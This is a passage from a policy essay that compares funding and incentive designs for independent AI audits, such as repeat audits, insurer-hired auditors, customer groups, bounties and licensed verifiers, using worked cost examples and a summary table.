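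Penalties can be much smaller when audits are cheap to repeat. Recalculating a bias audit from the same hiring records might cost only $2,400, in which case the fund could repeat every audit. If the recalculation always exposed a false result, a penalty of $24,000 would be enough, only a little more than the auditor's $21,600 fee.

Some evidence also comes from financial auditing. Lamoreaux (2016) studied foreign auditors of companies listed in the United States, comparing those in countries that allowed American inspections with those in countries that didn't. Auditors who could face an inspection warned more often that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' controls. Because the inspectors review the first auditor's work instead of repeating it, the study supports repeat audits only indirectly.

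Several people want something similar for AI. Kalkar and colleagues want an oversight body to review high-stakes audits, audits that attract credible complaints, and some chosen at random. An auditor whose conclusions were unsupported would have to redo the analysis at its own expense, and its record would affect which audits it got next. Brundage and colleagues want a non-profit "auditor of auditors" with government-approved standards.

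The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill that Congress has not passed, would let the Commerce Department order an extra assessment of the largest developers at any time, including to "reproduce or validate assessment findings". The text introduced in July doesn't require a different auditor to do the extra assessment, and an auditor that repeats its own work will probably miss the same things.

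An auditor could also prepare for a repeat if it knew one was coming. KPMG paid $50 million in 2019 to settle charges that included using leaked lists of the audits the American regulator planned to inspect. Its staff had improved their working papers for those audits before the inspectors arrived.

If auditors are scored on whether they agree with the second team, an auditor who finds an unusual fault that the second team misses would look inaccurate. Auditors would then be safer running only the tests that everyone else runs. Scoring agreement made sense in Gujarat because both teams measured the same chimney. For AI, it would be better to penalise an auditor only when the second team finds a serious fault that the first should have found.

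### Auditors hired by insurers

An insurer loses money when an audit misses a fault that later causes a claim. In 2002, Joshua Ronen, an accounting professor at New York University, proposed using this incentive to make financial audits more honest. A company would buy insurance against investors' losses from errors in its accounts, and the insurer would hire and pay the auditor. If the auditor approved the accounts, the policy would take effect on the agreed terms. The company would publish its cover and premium, so investors could see how risky the insurer thought the accounts were. No stock market seems to have tried this, so the evidence is mostly theoretical.

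Weil (2026) applies a similar idea to AI in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. Governments would require developers to carry liability insurance, and insurers would assess the risk themselves or hire outside evaluators. He cites the precedent of Underwriters Laboratories, a product tester that began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers who needed honest tests of electrical equipment. Brundage and colleagues also call insurers natural clients for auditors.

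The depth of audit the insurer buys depends on how much it could lose. Suppose a missed fault has a 10% chance of causing $1 million of harm. An insurer that covered all of it would expect to lose $100,000 and would spend the whole budget on a 20-day audit. If the policy paid at most $500,000, the expected loss would be $50,000, and the insurer would buy only about 14 days, which would give a 76% chance of finding the fault. The insurer ignores harm above the limit, which someone would still suffer.

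Weil accepts this for extreme catastrophes, which could cost more than any insurer can pay. He wants the law to make insurers disclose their risk assessments and to hold them liable for false ones. He also wants public oversight to continue for risks that premiums don't cover. He argues that many precautions against ordinary losses, such as better containment of AI agents, also make catastrophes less likely.

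Insurers can also protect themselves without paying for an audit, by raising the price or excluding a risk from the policy. In cyber insurance, the closest existing market, Romanosky and colleagues found in 2019 that many insurers charged flat rates, while more sophisticated ones used security questionnaires, which don't by themselves involve paying anyone to look for faults.

AI insurance is growing, but it is voluntary. Weil notes that Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018 and that Lloyd's underwriters back policies covering losses from chatbot errors. AIUC ties insurance for AI agents to certification against its own standard. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) lists reasons AI is hard to insure. Many companies build on the same few models, so one fault could cause claims everywhere at once, and insurers can't easily see why a model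 behaves as it does. A cautious insurer might pay for better audits or refuse cover, and refusing is simpler when the law doesn't require insurance.

### Auditors chosen by investors or customers

Mayhew and Pike (2004) ran an experimental market in which participants played managers, investors and auditors. Auditors compromised their independence significantly less often when investors, rather than managers, could hire and fire them. The experiment isolates the effect of who chooses the auditor, which the Gujarat study couldn't do, but it leaves out the years of personal contact and the complicated evidence of a real audit.

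Real investors also make less use of their power. Shareholders of listed companies often vote on the auditor, but they nearly always approve the one the board proposes. Each shareholder would have to spend time investigating auditors for a benefit that mostly goes to the others.

For AI, the nearest equivalent to investors would be the customers who rely on a system. Suppose ten hospitals use the same diagnostic tool and each would lose $10,000 if an audit missed a fault. The first day of auditing is worth about $1,000 to a single hospital but costs $1,200, so no hospital would buy any auditing alone. Together they would lose $100,000, so it is worth spending the whole $24,000 on twenty days of auditing, at $2,400 each.

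A hospital that refused to pay would benefit from the audit anyway, so the group might never form. A trade association could organise the group, or the seller could include the cost of the audit in its price while the customers chose the auditor. The seller could still refuse access unless the customers had enough bargaining power to require it in their contracts. Customers' interests are also narrower than the public's. The hospitals would want to know whether the tool misses tumours, but a bank that uses a general-purpose model has little reason to pay for tests of whether the model could help someone build a weapon.

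### Bounties for each fault

A bounty pays people only for the faults they find. Software companies have long used bounties to find security flaws, and AI developers use them too. In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to break a new safeguard on its model Claude. About 340 people spent an estimated 3,700 hours trying, and Anthropic paid $55,000 to the few who succeeded. This comes to about $15 an hour, roughly a tenth of the hourly rate of an auditor who charges $1,200 a day.

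In the example, someone who would earn $24,000 for finding the fault would work for 11 days and have a 67% chance of finding it. An extra day is worth working as long as the bounty multiplied by that day's chance of success is more than the $800 the day costs. But if only one system in four has a fault, even the first day would bring in only $600 on average, so nobody who cared only about the money would start. The bounty would have to exceed $32,000 to make even one day worthwhile.

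Bounties pay only for faults found, so they attract the least effort to the safest systems, where readers of an audit most want to know whether anyone has looked. They could also discourage auditors from improving, because if developers respond to better auditing by fixing their models, auditors who depend on bounties earn less as their work improves. It seems wiser to pay auditors for every competent audit and take money away only when they miss something they should have caught.

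Kalkar and colleagues reject paying verifiers more for finding more failures, just as they reject paying for favourable results. An auditor paid this way could report one fault as five, exaggerate minor faults or ignore risks that are hard to count. The developer also usually decides which reports deserve a bounty, so it can refuse to pay for an embarrassing one. Bounties probably work best in addition to a normal audit, for clear questions such as whether anyone can get past a particular safeguard.

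### Licensed verifiers and who would pay them

Many American proposals would have governments license private organisations to check AI systems. In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) argue that legislatures struggle to turn their aims into technical requirements, while leaving the standards to industry takes decisions about values away from elected governments. In their model, governments would set the goals, and developers would have to buy oversight from licensed private regulators. In *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (Washington Examiner, 2026), Hadfield adds that the best independent testers now depend on whatever access they can negotiate, and that licensing would draw money and talent into the field.

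Licensing verifiers doesn't determine who pays them. The FRONTIER Act would require developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years to hire a licensed verifier, which would report at least every six months. The developer would choose the verifier and presumably pay it. OpenAI supports the bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* (2026).

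The bill also bans payments that depend on the results of a separate yearly compliance audit. It leaves conflict-of-interest rules for licensed verifiers to the Commerce Department.

Fathom, a non-profit that promotes this kind of licensing, describes a voluntary version in *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI* but does not specify who would pay the verifiers. Developers would seek certificates to show that their products meet a high standard, and states could also protect certified developers from some lawsuits. A developer that wants a certificate mainly for legal protection has an incentive to look for the cheapest one. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that a badly built system could do more to protect AI companies than people.

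The threat of losing its licence can still make a verifier work longer. Suppose the licence is worth $1.2 million in future profit, and a missed fault has a 2% chance of being discovered and leading to the loss of the licence. The expected loss from missing a fault is then $24,000, so a verifier on a fixed fee works 11 days and has a 67% chance of finding the fault.

The FRONTIER Act would both strengthen and weaken verifiers' incentives to do careful work. The government would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had verified failed to keep catastrophic risks at an acceptable level, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. This would give verifiers a strong reason to look for problems and put them in writing. But the bill would also protect licensed verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes, including claims that they did too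 little work, with an exception for deaths and serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct. The protection might persuade more firms to enter the market, but it would remove most of the threat of lawsuits, which is one of the main reasons financial auditors have to be careful.

Weil doubts that licensing can solve the problem of developers choosing their own verifiers. To tell which verifiers were too lenient, a government would need much of the expertise it had hoped to hire from the private sector. He prefers insurers because they lose money automatically when they are wrong.

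### The designs on one budget

| Design | Who pays | Who chooses the auditor | What an extra day earns | Days worked | Chance of finding the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fixed fee | Developer | Developer | Nothing, but less risk from a miss | 7 | 50% |
| Levy, with payment at milestones | All developers | Fund manager | Nothing, but less risk from a miss | 7, unless the plan requires more | 50% |
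| Contracted days | Developer | Developer | $400, up to the agreed number | 20 | 86% |
| Contracted days, with $400 of computing a day | Developer | Developer | $400, up to the agreed number | 15 | 78% |
| Shared reserve | A fund | Fund manager | Nothing, if the fund pays only the auditor's costs | 16, or 26 where something looks odd | 80% or 93% |
| Fixed fee with repeat audits | Developer or a fund | Either | Nothing, but much less risk from a miss | 16 | 80% |
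| Insurer | Developer, through its premium | Insurer | $400 | 14 to 20 | 76% to 86% |
| Group of customers | Customers | Customers | $400 | 20 | 86% |
| Bounty | Developer or a fund | Nobody, since anyone can try | A chance of the bounty | 11, or none if faults are rare | 67% or 0% |
| Licensed verifier on a fixed fee | Developer | Developer, from a licensed list | Nothing, but less risk of losing the licence | 11 | 67% |

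These numbers depend on invented costs and on a fault that is fairly easy to find, so they are more useful for showing which designs change the auditor's work than for predicting how well any design would perform.

The table also covers only the chance of finding the fault, not the chance of reporting it. Suppose auditors report half of the faults they find when the developer chooses and pays them, and 90% when a fund does. Twenty contracted days under the developer's control give an audit quality of 43%. A levy with a plain fixed fee gives 45%, even though the audit is much shallower. In this example, buying more days and taking the choice of auditor away from the developer improve audit quality by about the same amount.

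Combining them works much better. If a fund spends a tenth of the $24,000 on repeats and the rest on 18 contracted days, the auditor has an 83% chance of finding the fault and audit quality is 75%. If running the fund costs another tenth, the auditor works 16 days and quality is still 72%. A plain fixed fee paid by the developer gives a quality of 25%.

### Costs, shortages, lobbying and secrets

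A compulsory $24,000 audit would burden small developers far more than large ones. A levy can reduce this burden. At 0.05% of capital spending, a start-up that invests $2 million would owe $1,000. Larger companies would have to cover the rest of the audit's cost and might resent paying to audit their future competitors. It seems reasonable to exempt small developers of low-risk systems. Kalkar and colleagues would require outside checks only where the possible harm justifies them, so the same model might need a check for screening job applicants but not for drafting emails.

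The shortage of auditors is harder to solve, because deeper audits take more of their time. An auditor with 230 working days a year can do about 33 seven-day audits or 11 twenty-day audits. If every system has a fault, the short audits find about 16 faults a year and the long ones about 10. Requiring a minimum number of days is therefore a poor idea for ordinary systems when auditors are scarce. It makes more sense for a few systems where a single missed fault could be disastrous, or where setting up access takes so long that a short audit leaves little time for testing.

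Over time, steady money from a levy could pay to train more people. Kalkar and colleagues would set aside part of their fund for training, new firms and shared testing methods. They would also let specialists work together under one lead organisation, so that a small biology group could test for biological risks even if it couldn't audit a whole company.

A fund manager would be an obvious target for lobbying, since a developer could try to influence one office instead of each auditor separately. Kalkar and colleagues propose fixed terms for the committee that assigns audits, published rules, a yearly audit of the fund and a public body that approves its budget. The companies would have no role in governing the fund. Random assignment, as in Gujarat, leaves lobbyists less to influence, but it could send a team that knows hiring software to examine a model's cyberattack skills. Choosing at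 random among auditors qualified for the job would avoid most of both problems, though in frontier AI there might be only two or three to choose from.

Assigned auditors would also learn the secrets of several competing developers. Financial auditors work for competitors too, but an AI developer's training methods may be worth far more to a rival than a company's accounts. Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that no tested standard exists for how much protection this information needs. Developers will resist giving access if the protection is too weak, but they can use secrecy to hide bad results if it is too strong. Auditors could agree not to work for a direct competitor for a year or two, but in such a small market this would quickly leave the fund with no auditors to assign.
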